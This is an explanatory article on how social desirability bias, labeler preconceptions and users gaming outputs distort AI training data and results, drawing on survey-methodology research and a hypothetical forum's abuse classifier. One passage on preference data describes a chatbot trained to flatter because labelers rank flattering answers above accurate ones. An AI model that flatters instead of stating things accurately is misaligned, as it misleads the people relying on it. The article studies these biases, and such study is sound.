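# Social desirability, labeler preconceptions and gaming toward preferred outcomes: three human biases in AI data and results

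## How human answers become AI data and results

Developers build many AI systems from human judgments. People answer surveys, sort examples into categories and choose between a chatbot's replies, and a learning program turns those judgments into a model. Other people then read the model's output and act on it. Three human tendencies can distort this process. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good by prevailing norms, whether or not they are true. A labeler preconception is a belief, held before seeing an item, that changes the label a person gives it. Gaming toward a preferred outcome, or gaming for short, means changing a system's inputs, settings or feedback because its result is unwelcome.

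Some lists of AI biases use the term "gamification" for this last behavior, in which a user keeps adjusting a system until it gives the result he wants. "Gaming" is clearer, because gamification normally means adding points, badges, rankings or other game elements to an activity that is not a game, as when a labeling website ranks its fastest workers.

### From a survey to a moderator's screen

The operators of a hypothetical online forum want software to find abusive comments. They need a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, here "abusive" and "not abusive".

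People disagree about where abuse begins, so the forum's staff first survey 1,000 members about which kinds of comment should be removed. They base the labelers' instructions on the answers. Eckman's *AAPOR short course 2026*, prepared for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, divides answering a survey question into four steps: working out what the question means (comprehension), recalling something relevant (retrieval), forming a view (judgment) and reporting it (response). People skip steps or go back, and any step can go wrong. For example, a member who enjoys trading insults every evening might say the forum should remove insults about a person's looks, because he thinks a decent person would say so. If enough members do the same, the instructions will be stricter than the members' real tolerance, and the staff can't detect this from the answers alone.

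In the next step, labeling, the staff collect 10,000 comments and send each one to three labelers, who mark it as abusive or not. The majority decides. A label is the category, rating or choice that someone attaches to an item, and a labeler (many papers say "annotator") can be an employee, a paid online worker or another AI model. A labeler who already thinks that supporters of one party are aggressive may read an ambiguous joke from one of them as an attack, but accept the same joke from someone else. Vague instructions make this more likely. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, give the example of labelers who, without clear guidelines, flag the phrase "queer pride" as political or inappropriate.

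Labeling is much like answering a survey. Beck's thesis on annotation describes it as a structured task with a stimulus and fixed response options, and reports an experiment on hate speech labeling that varied the screen design. Eckman's course matches correct answers to correct labels, the interviewer's influence to the annotator's, and "who responds?" to "who labels?". But a respondent asked for an opinion is usually the best authority on it and so knows when the answer is false, whereas a labeler reports on something external and can be sincere but wrong.

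The staff then split the labeled comments into two sets. About 8,000 become training data, which the program learns from by adjusting its internal numbers until its output is close to the labels. The staff hold back the other 2,000 as test data to check how well the finished classifier does on new comments. The classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, and the staff count how often the scores lead to the same verdict as the labels.

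That count can mislead because the same labelers supplied both sets. If they all lean the same way, a classifier that has learned their bias will score higher on the test than one that hasn't. Maghool and Ceravolo draw the problem as three overlapping circles representing what the model has learned, what the data contain and what the real situation requires. Ordinary testing compares the model with the data but not with what the real situation requires.

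The staff need a reference standard, an independent measure of the truth against which they can check answers or labels. For a program that looks for tumors in scans, biopsy results can serve this purpose. There is no equally firm standard for abuse. The forum could ask a panel to apply a written rule to a sample of comments with the commenters' names removed, which would exclude beliefs about the commenters but not beliefs about the words. Even in medicine, the standard can be wrong. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* includes "reference standard bias" among the errors that annotators can introduce. Some items may also have no single correct label, so people who disagree need not be mistaken. Maghool and Ceravolo imagine three people labeling a review of a product that came late but with very helpful customer service. One cares about punctuality and marks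 it negative, another cares about service and marks it positive, and a third marks it neutral.

The forum also has a chatbot that explains to people why their comments disappeared. Labelers compare two draft explanations and pick the better one, and their choices are preference data. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A labeler who thinks the forum is too strict may prefer the more apologetic draft, regardless of which one states the rule correctly. Maghool and Ceravolo sketch a similar case in which labelers keep ranking flattering answers above accurate but challenging ones, so the training rewards flattery.

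The last person in this path is a moderator, who sees each new comment with its score. The software hides comments that score above 0.7, including one by a member she likes, which scored 0.74. She can raise the threshold to 0.8, repost the comment without its last line, or click "wrong". Any of these could be gaming or a fair correction. In another of Maghool and Ceravolo's cases, a team trains a classifier on public forums and later installs it in a private messaging app, where it mistakes sarcasm and slang for abuse. A moderator who raises the threshold there is repairing a real fault. Her reason distinguishes her from the moderator whose favorite member was affected, but the software records only the change. Developers may also use moderators' clicks as labels when they retrain the classifier, a loop that *Deep social neuroscience* describes as a way for bias to grow.

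### Why more labels do not remove a bias

Statisticians distinguish bias from noise, although people often use "bias" for any error in data. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) describe bias as a systematic distortion of a result. Labelers add bias, for example, if they all read one group's slang as hostile. Noise is random error, such as a labeler occasionally clicking the wrong button, which can distort any single measurement but evens out on average.

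Shared bias and random noise both contribute to the error in an average of labels. Suppose half of readers, judging carefully, would call a comment abusive. If "abusive" counts as 1 and "not abusive" as 0, the true average is 0.5. The forum's labelers share a preconception that pushes their average up to 0.6, a bias of 0.1. Single labels have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 0.5. If the labelers work independently, the noise left in an average of *n* labels, called its standard error, is 0.5/√*n*. The typical total error is √(bias² + standard error²).

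| Number of labels | Standard error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.103 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1005 |

Going from 25 labels to 2,500 costs a hundred times as much and cuts the noise to a tenth. The total error falls only from 0.14 to just over 0.10, and it can't go below 0.10 because more labels don't reduce the bias. The staff do become more confident, though. With 25 labels, a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8, which is wide but contains the true value of 0.5. With 2,500, it runs from 0.58 to 0.62 and excludes the true value. Nobody buys 2,500 labels for one comment, but a classifier learns from patterns across many comments, and it is not unusual to have 2,500 labels on comments that share one slang word.

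Majority voting amplifies a bias that labelers share. If each labeler has a 60% chance of saying "abusive", a panel of three reaches that verdict about 65% of the time, a panel of 25 about 85% of the time, and a panel of 2,500 almost always. A comment that splits readers then enters the training data labeled simply as abuse. High agreement among labelers doesn't rule out this bias, because people who share a preconception agree more often.

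Adding labelers does not remove a bias that they share. If half the labelers leaned 0.1 toward "abusive" and half leaned 0.1 the other way, the leans would cancel in the average and a larger pool would help. If four in five leaned 0.1 toward "abusive" and the rest leaned 0.1 the other way, a bias of 0.06 would remain. The makeup of the pool therefore matters as much as its size, for survey respondents as well as labelers. Respondents' leans seldom cancel, because a norm that makes one answer look good tends to push most people in the same direction. When a single moderator adjusts her own threshold, no one else's lean can offset the change.

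### Where published lists of AI biases put the three tendencies

The best-known list of biases that affect AI is probably NIST's, in which Schwartz and colleagues sort about fifty entries into three groups. Systemic biases come from the way institutions work, statistical biases from unrepresentative samples and faulty processing, and human biases from errors of thought. The human group includes "annotator reporting", "human reporting", "confirmation" and "user interaction" bias. It has no entry called "social desirability" or "gamification", though Schwartz and colleagues say that the list is not exhaustive. They also describe human biases as implicit, so that knowing about them is not enough to control them. That description fits a labeler who does not notice his own preconception better than it fits a respondent who knows he is shading his answer or a moderator who knows whose comment she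 wants restored.

In *Biases in AI*, a review of the ethics of AI in healthcare, Hofmann (2025) distinguishes input bias in the training data, system bias in the design of the algorithm, and application bias in the way people use the result. Under this scheme, slanted answers and labels are input bias, and gaming is application bias. However, Hofmann defines bias as a distortion in human judgment, whereas the statistical definition concerns a distortion in the result, and either can occur without the other. Opposite misjudgments may cancel out and leave the average correct, and a survey that happens to miss everyone who works nights can be badly biased even if nobody misjudged anything.

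In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) start from roughly 200 cognitive biases in the psychological literature and pick 20 that seem relevant to AI, four for each of five stages of human decision-making. Social desirability is one of the 20. They place it in the value attribution stage, along with the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect spreads to others. This placement is a little strange, since they describe the bias as concerning what people say when they think a certain answer is expected, and a person can say one thing and value another. They ask whether people also give such answers to a chatbot, and leave the question open.

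Gaming is the hardest of the three biases to find. *Generic risks and biases*, a guideline from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, has an entry for user interaction bias, in which users impose their own biases and behavior on data or results. However, its example is a system that absorbs bias from a live group discussion it trains on, and nobody there is adjusting anything to get a preferred result. The entry on confirmation bias has a closer example. Searching for "Are dogs better than cats?" returns articles that favor dogs, and reversing the question returns articles that favor cats. A person who tried both questions and kept the one whose results he preferred would be gaming the search.

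Lists like these help check that a project has not overlooked something. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) explain why the check should be wide in *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants: prejudice can enter at any point, from the choice of the problem to the deployment of the system. But the lists mostly name biases without measuring them. Maghool and Ceravolo describe 30 types and give a worked example of each, mainly to illustrate how an error could arise. For instance, they write that one threshold might give 90% precision overall and 70% for a minority group (precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag). These figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

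Listing a bias thus does not show that it is large, or even present, in a given dataset. Researchers have to test for it with a comparison designed for the purpose, such as showing labelers the same comment under different authors' names. Draws, Rieger and colleagues warn in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that cognitive biases in the work of paid online labelers go unnoticed in practice unless someone specifically tests or controls for them.

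## What social desirability bias is and how it is measured

The forum's staff could not tell from the survey answers alone whether members had adjusted them to look better. Survey researchers have faced the same problem since the 1950s, mostly with questions about voting, drugs, prejudice and cheating, and have tried several methods to address it.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. It can push a result up, as when people claim votes they never cast, or down, as when they deny taking drugs. For a yes-or-no question, the error is the reported percentage minus the true one. If 60% of people voted and 70% tell an interviewer that they did, the survey is 10 percentage points too high. The share of false answers is larger among people with something to hide. Nonvoters make up 40% of this population, so if all the voters answered truthfully, a quarter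 of the nonvoters claimed a vote.

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided social desirability bias into two components. Impression management is knowingly shading an answer for an audience, and self-deceptive enhancement is giving a flattering answer that one believes. An anonymous form may get a man to admit that he skipped an election, but it won't help if he has persuaded himself that he voted, because he will give the form the same answer he gives an interviewer.

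Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, set out four conditions that must all hold for this kind of error to occur. The respondent has someone in mind whose reaction matters to him, such as the interviewer, a spouse in the next room or himself. He thinks this person could learn his answer, believes the person prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer if he doesn't give it. The consequence is often embarrassment, but it can be a fine or prison, so Blair and colleagues use the broader term "sensitivity bias", which also covers a citizen who praises a dictator out of fear rather than to look good. *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007), a paper on surveys of racial attitudes, lists similar conditions: a strong wish for approval, a lack of privacy and a clear idea of which answer looks better,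 none of which is enough without the others.

### One false answer, several causes

Suppose six people who didn't vote in an election all answer "yes" when a survey asks whether they voted. Ann knows she didn't vote but doesn't want the interviewer to think less of her. This is called impression management. Ben thinks of himself as someone who always votes and sincerely believes he voted this time. This is called self-deceptive enhancement. The other four also answer incorrectly, but for reasons other than social desirability.

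Carla says "yes" to most questions whatever their content, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. If the survey had asked "Did you miss the election?", she would also have said "yes", and that answer would have been true. Dev wants to finish the online version, so he clicks the first option on every screen. Putting "no" first would reverse his answer. If every respondent sees "yes" first, answers like Dev's all push the result toward "yes" instead of cancelling out.

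Elena read in the invitation that the study tests whether reminder letters get people to vote. Cues like this, which let participants guess what the researchers hope to find, are called demand characteristics. Elena received a letter and would like the study to succeed, so she is pleasing the researchers rather than following a general norm. She might deny having voted if she thought they wanted to show that letters don't work. Farid honestly believes he voted because he clearly remembers standing in line at the polling station, but that was two years ago.

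Official voting records would show that all six are wrong, but not why. To separate the causes, a researcher has to change something about the survey and see whose answers change. Carla's answer changes when the question is reversed, Dev's changes when the options are shuffled, and a neutral invitation removes Elena's cue. Privacy should help Ann answer truthfully. Ben and Farid are the hardest to tell apart, since both believe what they say. Blair and colleagues count an error as sensitivity bias if the person can't admit the truth even to himself, but not if he simply didn't make the effort to remember. Wording that helps people recall the right election should correct Farid's answer but may not change Ben's.

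### Scales that score the respondent

A researcher can try to measure how strongly a person leans toward flattering answers in general, rather than checking single answers. The Marlowe–Crowne scale, which Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published in 1960, has 33 true-or-false statements about conduct that people approve of but seldom achieve. An item in this style would be "I am never rude to anyone, even when I am tired." Someone who claims many of these virtues is probably not telling the truth about all of them. Crowne and Marlowe began with 50 items and had psychologists and graduate students at Ohio State University judge which answer to each looked better. They kept the 47 on which at least 90% of the judges agreed, then narrowed those to the 33 that separated high scorers from low scorers.

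This scale yields a single total, so Ann and Ben could get the same score. Paulhus designed the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR) to tell them apart. People rate 40 statements, 20 for each component, from 1 (not true) to 7 (very true). The self-deceptive half covers great confidence in one's memory, a sense of control over events and similar claims. Only extreme ratings, normally a 6 or a 7, earn a point. Half of the statements in each part are worded in reverse, so a person has to reject them to score. Carla, who agrees with everything, would get 10 out of 20 on each part instead of 20. Total scores on the BIDR and the Marlowe–Crowne scale correlate at 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match.

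Researchers use such scores to drop high scorers from a study or to adjust their other answers downward. The personality psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa objected that high scorers may simply be better behaved. Suppose two people mark "true" next to "I always give back extra change." One is lying and the other is telling the truth, but both get the same point. If a researcher then lowers both people's ratings of their own honesty, the liar's rating becomes more accurate but the honest person's becomes less accurate.

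Some evidence supports McCrae and Costa. High scorers also tend to describe themselves as agreeable and conscientious, which fits the idea that the scales measure real character, although people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire would presumably do so on another. Stronger evidence comes from some psychological tests that predicted outcomes much less well after researchers corrected them for social desirability. If the correction had removed only error, prediction should have improved. Crowne himself later argued that the style is part of a person's character, and that excluding people with very favorable views of themselves biases the sample.

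The scales also don't match what a survey needs, because they score a person, while the temptation to distort an answer depends on the question and the audience. Blair and colleagues point out that people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others.

### Checking answers against records

Comparing people's answers with records of what they did settles more than a scale can. Voting suits this approach because many places keep a public list of who voted, though not of how they voted. In 1952, 74% of respondents to the first National Election Study, an academic survey of US voters, reported voting, while official turnout was 63%. Some of that gap could arise without any false answers, for example if voters are more willing than nonvoters to take part in surveys. To find out, researchers must match each respondent to their voting record, which was technically difficult for decades.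 Blair and colleagues report that the most recent matching studies attribute much of the gap to misreporting, but misreporting includes cases like Farid's as well as Ann's.

People are less likely to misreport drug use by mistake. Blair and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it.

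Researchers can also use records to test whether the way of asking matters. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, questioned recent graduates of a university about good and bad parts of their academic history. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, and compared the answers with the university's records. Graduates admitted more on the web than to an interviewer, and their web answers were more accurate. Results for the automated telephone system fell in between. Without the records, the higher rate of admissions on the web could have been explained by the form attracting different people, or by web users confessing to things they hadn't done.

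According to Höglinger and Jann's summary of the results in *More is not always better*, false denials of poor performance were most common with an interviewer but remained frequent in the two groups without one. Kreuter and colleagues also found that graduates' actual records affected whether they found a question sensitive. A pretest that asks people at large which questions embarrass them can therefore miss sensitive ones. A question about failed courses won't bother people who never failed one, and they may be most of the test group.

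Face-to-face surveys can offer privacy too. Interviewers have used secret ballots, physical screens, and recorded questions played through headphones so that bystanders can't hear them. According to Blair and colleagues, such measures reduce bias without making the estimate noisier. But the researchers, or a government that obtains the data, can often link an answer back to the person later.

### Randomized response

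In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to protect respondents by ensuring that nobody else ever learns which statement their answer refers to. Suppose a university wants to know how many students cheated on an exam. Each student spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see, which lands on "I cheated" with probability 0.7 and "I did not cheat" with probability 0.3. The student says only whether that statement is true. A "yes" can come from a cheater who got "I cheated" or from a student who didn't cheat and got "I did not cheat", and the interviewer can't tell which.

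The university can still work out the total. Let π be the share of students who cheated, *p* the probability of landing on "I cheated", and λ the share who answer "yes". Then

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π), which gives π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

If 38% say "yes", the estimated share of cheaters is (0.38 + 0.7 − 1) / (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.4 = 20%. This matches a direct count, since among 1,000 students with 200 cheaters, 140 cheaters and 240 honest students would answer "yes", for a total of 380, or 38%.

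The protection is only partial. Of those 380 students, 140 cheated, so a "yes" raises the chance that a particular student cheated from 20% to 37%. Moving *p* closer to 0.5 would give more privacy, but at exactly 0.5 half of the students would answer "yes" no matter how many cheated, so the survey would yield no information.

Warner's method protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise. The variance of the estimate is λ(1 − λ) / [*n*(2*p* − 1)²], or 1.47/*n* here. If everyone answered a direct question truthfully, the variance would be π(1 − π)/*n*, or 0.16/*n*. The variance under Warner's method is therefore about nine times as large, and the university would need over 9,000 students to match the precision of 1,000 truthful direct answers. With 1,000 students, the standard error is 3.8 points for Warner's method and 1.3 points for truthful direct answers. By the formula for total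 error in the forum example, randomized response has the lower total error at this sample size only if false answers would bias the direct estimate by more than three or four points.

Later researchers simplified the procedure. In the forced-response version, a coin toss decides whether the person answers truthfully or says "yes" regardless. The crosswise model instead presents two questions together, such as "Did you cheat?" and "Is your mother's birthday in January or February?", and the person reports only whether the answers are the same or different. The arithmetic is the same as Warner's, with the birthday in place of the spinner, as Wolter and Diekmann note in *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*. All these versions rely on people understanding the instructions, following them and believing that the procedure protects them.

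### List experiments

A list experiment conceals each respondent's answer about a sensitive item by asking only for a count. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group hears a short list of harmless items and reports how many apply, without saying which. The other group does the same with a list that also includes the sensitive item. Because the groups were assigned at random, any difference between their average counts should come from the sensitive item.

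Blair and colleagues illustrate this with Kramon's survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The harmless items included reading the newspaper about the campaign almost every day and meeting a politician personally. People who heard only the harmless items reported 1.73 of them on average. For a second group, the interviewers added "You received money from a party or politician", and the average was 1.93, which suggests that about 20% had received money. For a third group, they instead added voting for a party or politician because of such money, and the average was 1.96, which suggests that 23% had done so.

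These two results can't both be right, since money can't change the vote of someone who never received it. They conflict because the estimates are noisy, each with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The comparison with direct questions is still informative. When the interviewer asked outright, about as many people admitted receiving money as under indirect questioning, but far fewer admitted that it had changed their vote.

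Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment typically has 14 times the variance of a direct question, because only half of the sample hears the sensitive item and the harmless items add variation. In a survey of 2,000 people, the standard error is 1.1 points with a direct question and 4.1 points with a list, so the list would need 28,000 people to match the direct question. According to *Errata*, a later note that corrects several figures in the article's text, a list gets closer to the truth only if lying biases the direct answers by more than 5.6 points in a survey of 1,000 people, or 3.9 points in a survey of 2,000. By this test, 98 of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues collected were too small. Researchers can halve the variance by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive item to one of them.

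The method assumes that people include the sensitive item honestly in their count and that its presence does not change how they count the other items. It also fails to hide the answer of anyone who reports that every item applies, because that count must include the sensitive one. Designers therefore pick harmless items that rarely apply to the same person, such as paying union dues and giving money to the Tea Party, a conservative movement in the United States.

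### Whether a higher estimate is a truer one

Most studies of these methods have no record to check answers against. Researchers ask half of the sample directly and half indirectly, and if the indirect method produces a higher estimate of bad conduct, they conclude that it works better. Survey researchers call this the "more is better" assumption. In relying on it, they assume that the extra admissions are true and that everyone shades the answer in the same direction. The second assumption is doubtful for some questions. Höglinger and Jann mention the number of sexual partners, where men and women may feel pressure in opposite directions.

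A Mississippi election in November 2011 allowed researchers to compare survey answers with official results. The state voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found only 44% of likely voters opposed, yet 57.6% voted against it. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro then surveyed by telephone 2,655 people whom state records listed as having voted. In the 19 counties where these people lived, the official "no" vote was 65.3%. When interviewers asked directly, only 30% said they had voted "no".

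Lying explains only part of that 35-point gap, because nearly a fifth of the sample refused to answer or said they didn't know, and some claimed not to have voted. Among those who reported a vote, 40% said "no", which is still about 25 points too low.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tried three indirect methods on parts of the same sample. The first was a list experiment, and the second was an endorsement experiment, in which people rated the state's governor, half of them after hearing that he had campaigned for the amendment. The researchers took a lower rating from that half as a sign of opposition. In the third method, randomized response, people tossed a coin and were told to say "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. A "no" could come only from an opponent who had tossed tails, so doubling the share of "no" answers estimates the opposition. About 31.5% of those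 who answered said "no", which gives an estimate of 63%.

| Method | Average error in the "no" share across counties | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −23.6 points | 19% |
| List experiment | −14.9 points | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +6.9 points | under 1% |
| Randomized response | +4.0 points | 13% |

In Mississippi, the methods that found more opposition were closer to the truth, but there were signs that they didn't work entirely as intended. In a practice round, interviewers asked people to say "yes" if their coin showed heads or if they had voted. Everyone in the sample had voted, so everyone should have said "yes", but about 8% said "no". When asked how the coin had landed in that round, 65% of those who answered said heads. Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated the opposition on the assumption that some people had never tossed the coin, and got 54.9%. This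 is further from the official result than their first estimate, but still much closer than the estimate from the direct question. The list experiment also failed a statistical check of its assumptions.

Confusion among respondents could even have brought the randomized response estimate closer to the official result, because each mistaken "no" counts double and a "no" in this survey moved the estimate in that direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared counties and found that those where respondents made more mistakes in the practice round did not have higher estimates of opposition. This is some evidence against the effect, although they could not check whether any individual answer was true.

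Individual answers matter because an estimate can rise for two reasons. Fewer guilty people may deny the conduct (fewer false negatives), or more innocent people may be counted as guilty (more false positives). To separate the two, Höglinger and Jann needed misconduct they could observe, so they gave people a chance to cheat. They recruited 6,505 online workers in the United States and offered $2 to anyone who won a dice game. In one game, players won if they had correctly predicted the roll, and nobody could check the prediction. Höglinger and Jann could still estimate how many cheated, since only about one player in six should win by chance. In the other game, players won by rolling a six, and the software recorded the roll, so Höglinger and Jann knew exactly who had lied. Afterward they asked the players whether they had cheated.

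None of the indirect methods did better than asking directly. Two versions of randomized response, including the forced-response one, failed to reduce false answers. The crosswise model got more cheaters to admit cheating, but it also counted a substantial number of honest players as cheaters. In a study that compared only the totals, it would have looked successful.

The same fault appears when surveys ask about things that almost never happen. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) used the crosswise model to ask people whether they had received a donated organ or had ever had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The estimates were 8% and 5%, though the true figures are practically zero. Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test with 2,607 German students and 3,203 Swiss adults, and some crosswise estimates reached 15%. They attribute the errors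 to respondents who rushed through the survey and to birthday or house-number questions whose answers did not match the probabilities the calculation assumes.

Rushing can inflate crosswise estimates because someone who picks "same" or "different" at random adds, on average, half a positive case. If nobody has the disease and one person in ten answers at random, the crosswise model returns 5%. With three in ten it returns 15%. The error is larger when the conduct is rare, as sensitive conduct often is. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (2021), the gap between crosswise and direct estimates was smaller in the general population than among highly educated groups such as students. That makes the method hard to recommend for ordinary surveys, however one interprets the gap.

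The evidence on list experiments is mixed. In five of Wolter and Diekmann's six tests, the list estimate did not show false positives. But they also describe a study in Singapore by Riambau and Ostwald, in which a list experiment suggested that 12% of people had been invited to dinner with the prime minister. They describe a more worrying result from Kuhn and Vivyan, who asked people in New Zealand and London whether they had voted and checked each person against official records. The list experiment brought the total closer to the official turnout by counting some real voters as nonvoters, without making nonvoters more honest.

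Suppose that 60 of 100 people voted, but 75 say they did when an interviewer asks directly, because 15 nonvoters lie. A list experiment still counts those 15 as voters and also miscounts 10 voters as nonvoters, so it reports 65. The total is 5 points off instead of 15, but 25 people are in the wrong group instead of 15. A researcher who wanted only the turnout figure might accept that, but one who wanted to know what sort of people don't vote would be worse off than with the direct question.

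### How large the bias usually is

Rosenfeld and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case. They studied Mississippi counties where opposition to the amendment was unusually high for the level of Republican support, because they expected people there to hide their votes. Blair and colleagues looked more broadly, gathering every list experiment they could find from the method's first three decades, published or not. They kept the 264 in which researchers had predicted the direction of the error and had also asked the question directly. They measured bias as the direct answer minus the list estimate, so a plus sign means that people claimed more when asked directly.

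| Topic | Predicted error | Average difference | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Too low | −8 points | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting | Too high | +7 points | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too low | +4 points | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too low | −1 point | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too high | +14 points | +7 to +21 | 21 |
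| All topics | Too low | −4 points | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics | Too high | +12 points | +8 to +15 | 68 |

Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is usually below 10 points and sometimes close to zero. The results on prejudice surprised them, because people seem to report their racial attitudes about as readily to an interviewer as when a list hides their individual answers. This could mean that people are honest or that they don't trust the list either. The average bias is largest in studies about authoritarian regimes, where the motive may well be fear. Leaving those studies out would make the estimate of social desirability bias in the narrow sense even smaller.

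The bias varies widely between questions, however. For conduct that people were expected to exaggerate, the model puts 95% of true biases between −13 and +36 points, so a researcher can't assume that a new question will behave like the average one. The turnout result is also weaker evidence than Blair and colleagues suggest. They take it to mean that a wish to look good explains at most a small part of the overreporting in surveys, and that memory explains the rest. But they estimate the bias at 7 points, and early election surveys overstated turnout by 10 to 15, so the bias would account for around half of the error or more. The interval around their estimate is wide enough to allow for nearly all of the error or none of it.

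The biggest uncertainty comes from using one imperfect method to check another. False positives in a list experiment make people's direct answers look less honest than they were, while lies on the list make them look more honest. Compared with the official count in Mississippi, the direct question's estimate was 23.6 points too low and the list experiment's was 14.9 points too low. A researcher who compared only those two estimates would have measured a bias of about 9 points and missed the other 15.

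## Socially acceptable answers in AI data

When a labeler judges whether forum comments are abusive, his answers can reflect on him, though he has less to hide than a nonvoter who claims to have voted. If he marks a racist joke as acceptable, whoever checks his work may suspect that he found it funny. He might therefore flag a joke he privately considers harmless, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn a stricter standard than the labelers hold.

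### Labelers as respondents and as interviewers

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, argue that labelers resemble both the respondents and the interviewers in a survey. Respondents sometimes change a true answer when they report it to avoid revealing something sensitive, and labelers could do the same. Like interviewers, labelers handle the same question repeatedly, are trained and paid, and individually influence the data.

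They describe this mark with a model from research on interviewers. The label that labeler *k* gives to item *i* is

*L*(collected) = *f*(*L*(true), λₖ), with λₖ ~ N(0, Λ).

Here λₖ is the labeler's personal lean, and Λ, which differs from task to task, is the variance of the leans. The model assumes the leans average zero, which is why survey organizations use many interviewers and let none dominate the data. A norm that pushes most labelers the same way breaks this assumption.

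Researchers have tested several parts of the analogy on real labeling tasks. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which collecting two labels on separate screens, rather than on one, led to better models. Eckman's 2026 short course reports that, across five designs of one labeling task, the share of items labeled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, the share labeled hate speech from 27% to 34%, and the accuracy of models trained on the offensive-language labels from 77% to 80%. The order of items also matters, and there is early evidence that a very hateful post makes later ones look milder.

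One experiment offered half of its labelers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Some survey researchers think the option invites people to avoid the effort of answering, but the experiment found little sign of this.

These experiments concern effort, attention and context. The case that social desirability affects labels still rests on an analogy with surveys. The short course lists social desirability among the known problems of surveys but leaves open whether labels show the same problems. A direct test would give the same comments to two random groups of labelers, tell one group that their names will appear beside their labels, and compare the results. Tests like this are hard to find, for labels or for preference ratings. In one study of social desirability among crowd workers, Antin and Shaw used a list experiment to ask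 why people work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. People report their own motives, so a bias in those answers would not show that the same workers change their labels to seem acceptable.

It is hard to guess how large any such bias is. An online labeler usually works alone for a client he never meets, which removes most of the embarrassment. But the client sees his labels and may refuse to pay for them, which gives him a reason to choose the labels he thinks the client expects. That motive would be closer to Elena's wish to please the researchers than to Ann's wish to look like a good citizen. Preference ratings are probably more prone to this bias than factual labels. As Eckman and colleagues note, asking which of two replies is better is much like asking a survey question, and interviewers influence answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

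### Under-reported use of AI

Colleges and employers also ask people how much they use AI and write policies based on the answers. Surveys of the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Ling, Kale and Imas attribute much of the disagreement to social desirability. In an anonymous survey, they asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and other students' use of AI. About 60% said they used it themselves, but the students put the figure for their peers at 90%.

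The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* explains that students and their peers are the same population, so asking students about their own AI use and about their peers' should produce roughly the same number. To find out why it didn't, the researchers described the result to undergraduates in a second survey and asked how they interpreted it. According to The Hechinger Report, the 98 respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework alone. One thought students were hiding it for fear of expulsion.

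The rival explanation is that students overestimate how many of their peers use AI. They hear classmates talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, but don't notice when someone writes an essay without AI. One respondent suggested that a small group of heavy users makes everyone else think most students rely on it. Research on drinking supports this explanation, since it finds that students often overestimate how heavily their peers drink. The second survey can't show which explanation is right, because its respondents were guessing why other students had answered as they did, and those guesses could be as wrong as their estimates of how many students use AI.

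The gap could arise without any false answers or mistaken beliefs, depending on how the second question was worded. The Hechinger Report says 90% of the students said that the *average* student uses AI. If 60 students in 100 use it, the typical student is a user, and all 100 could truthfully say so. The two percentages are comparable only if the second question asked what share of students use AI, which is how the paper's abstract presents the figure. Even then, the 30-point gap is an upper limit on under-reporting only if students don't underestimate how many of their peers use AI.

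Students don't always hide their AI use. In a December 2025 survey of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, described in The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*, 95% said they used AI in at least one form, up from 66% in 2024. At most 5% of respondents, then, could have falsely denied using it. This doesn't prove that the Chicago students were honest, since both actual use and its acceptability may have changed between the surveys. Students may also admit to using AI but conceal that it wrote their essays.

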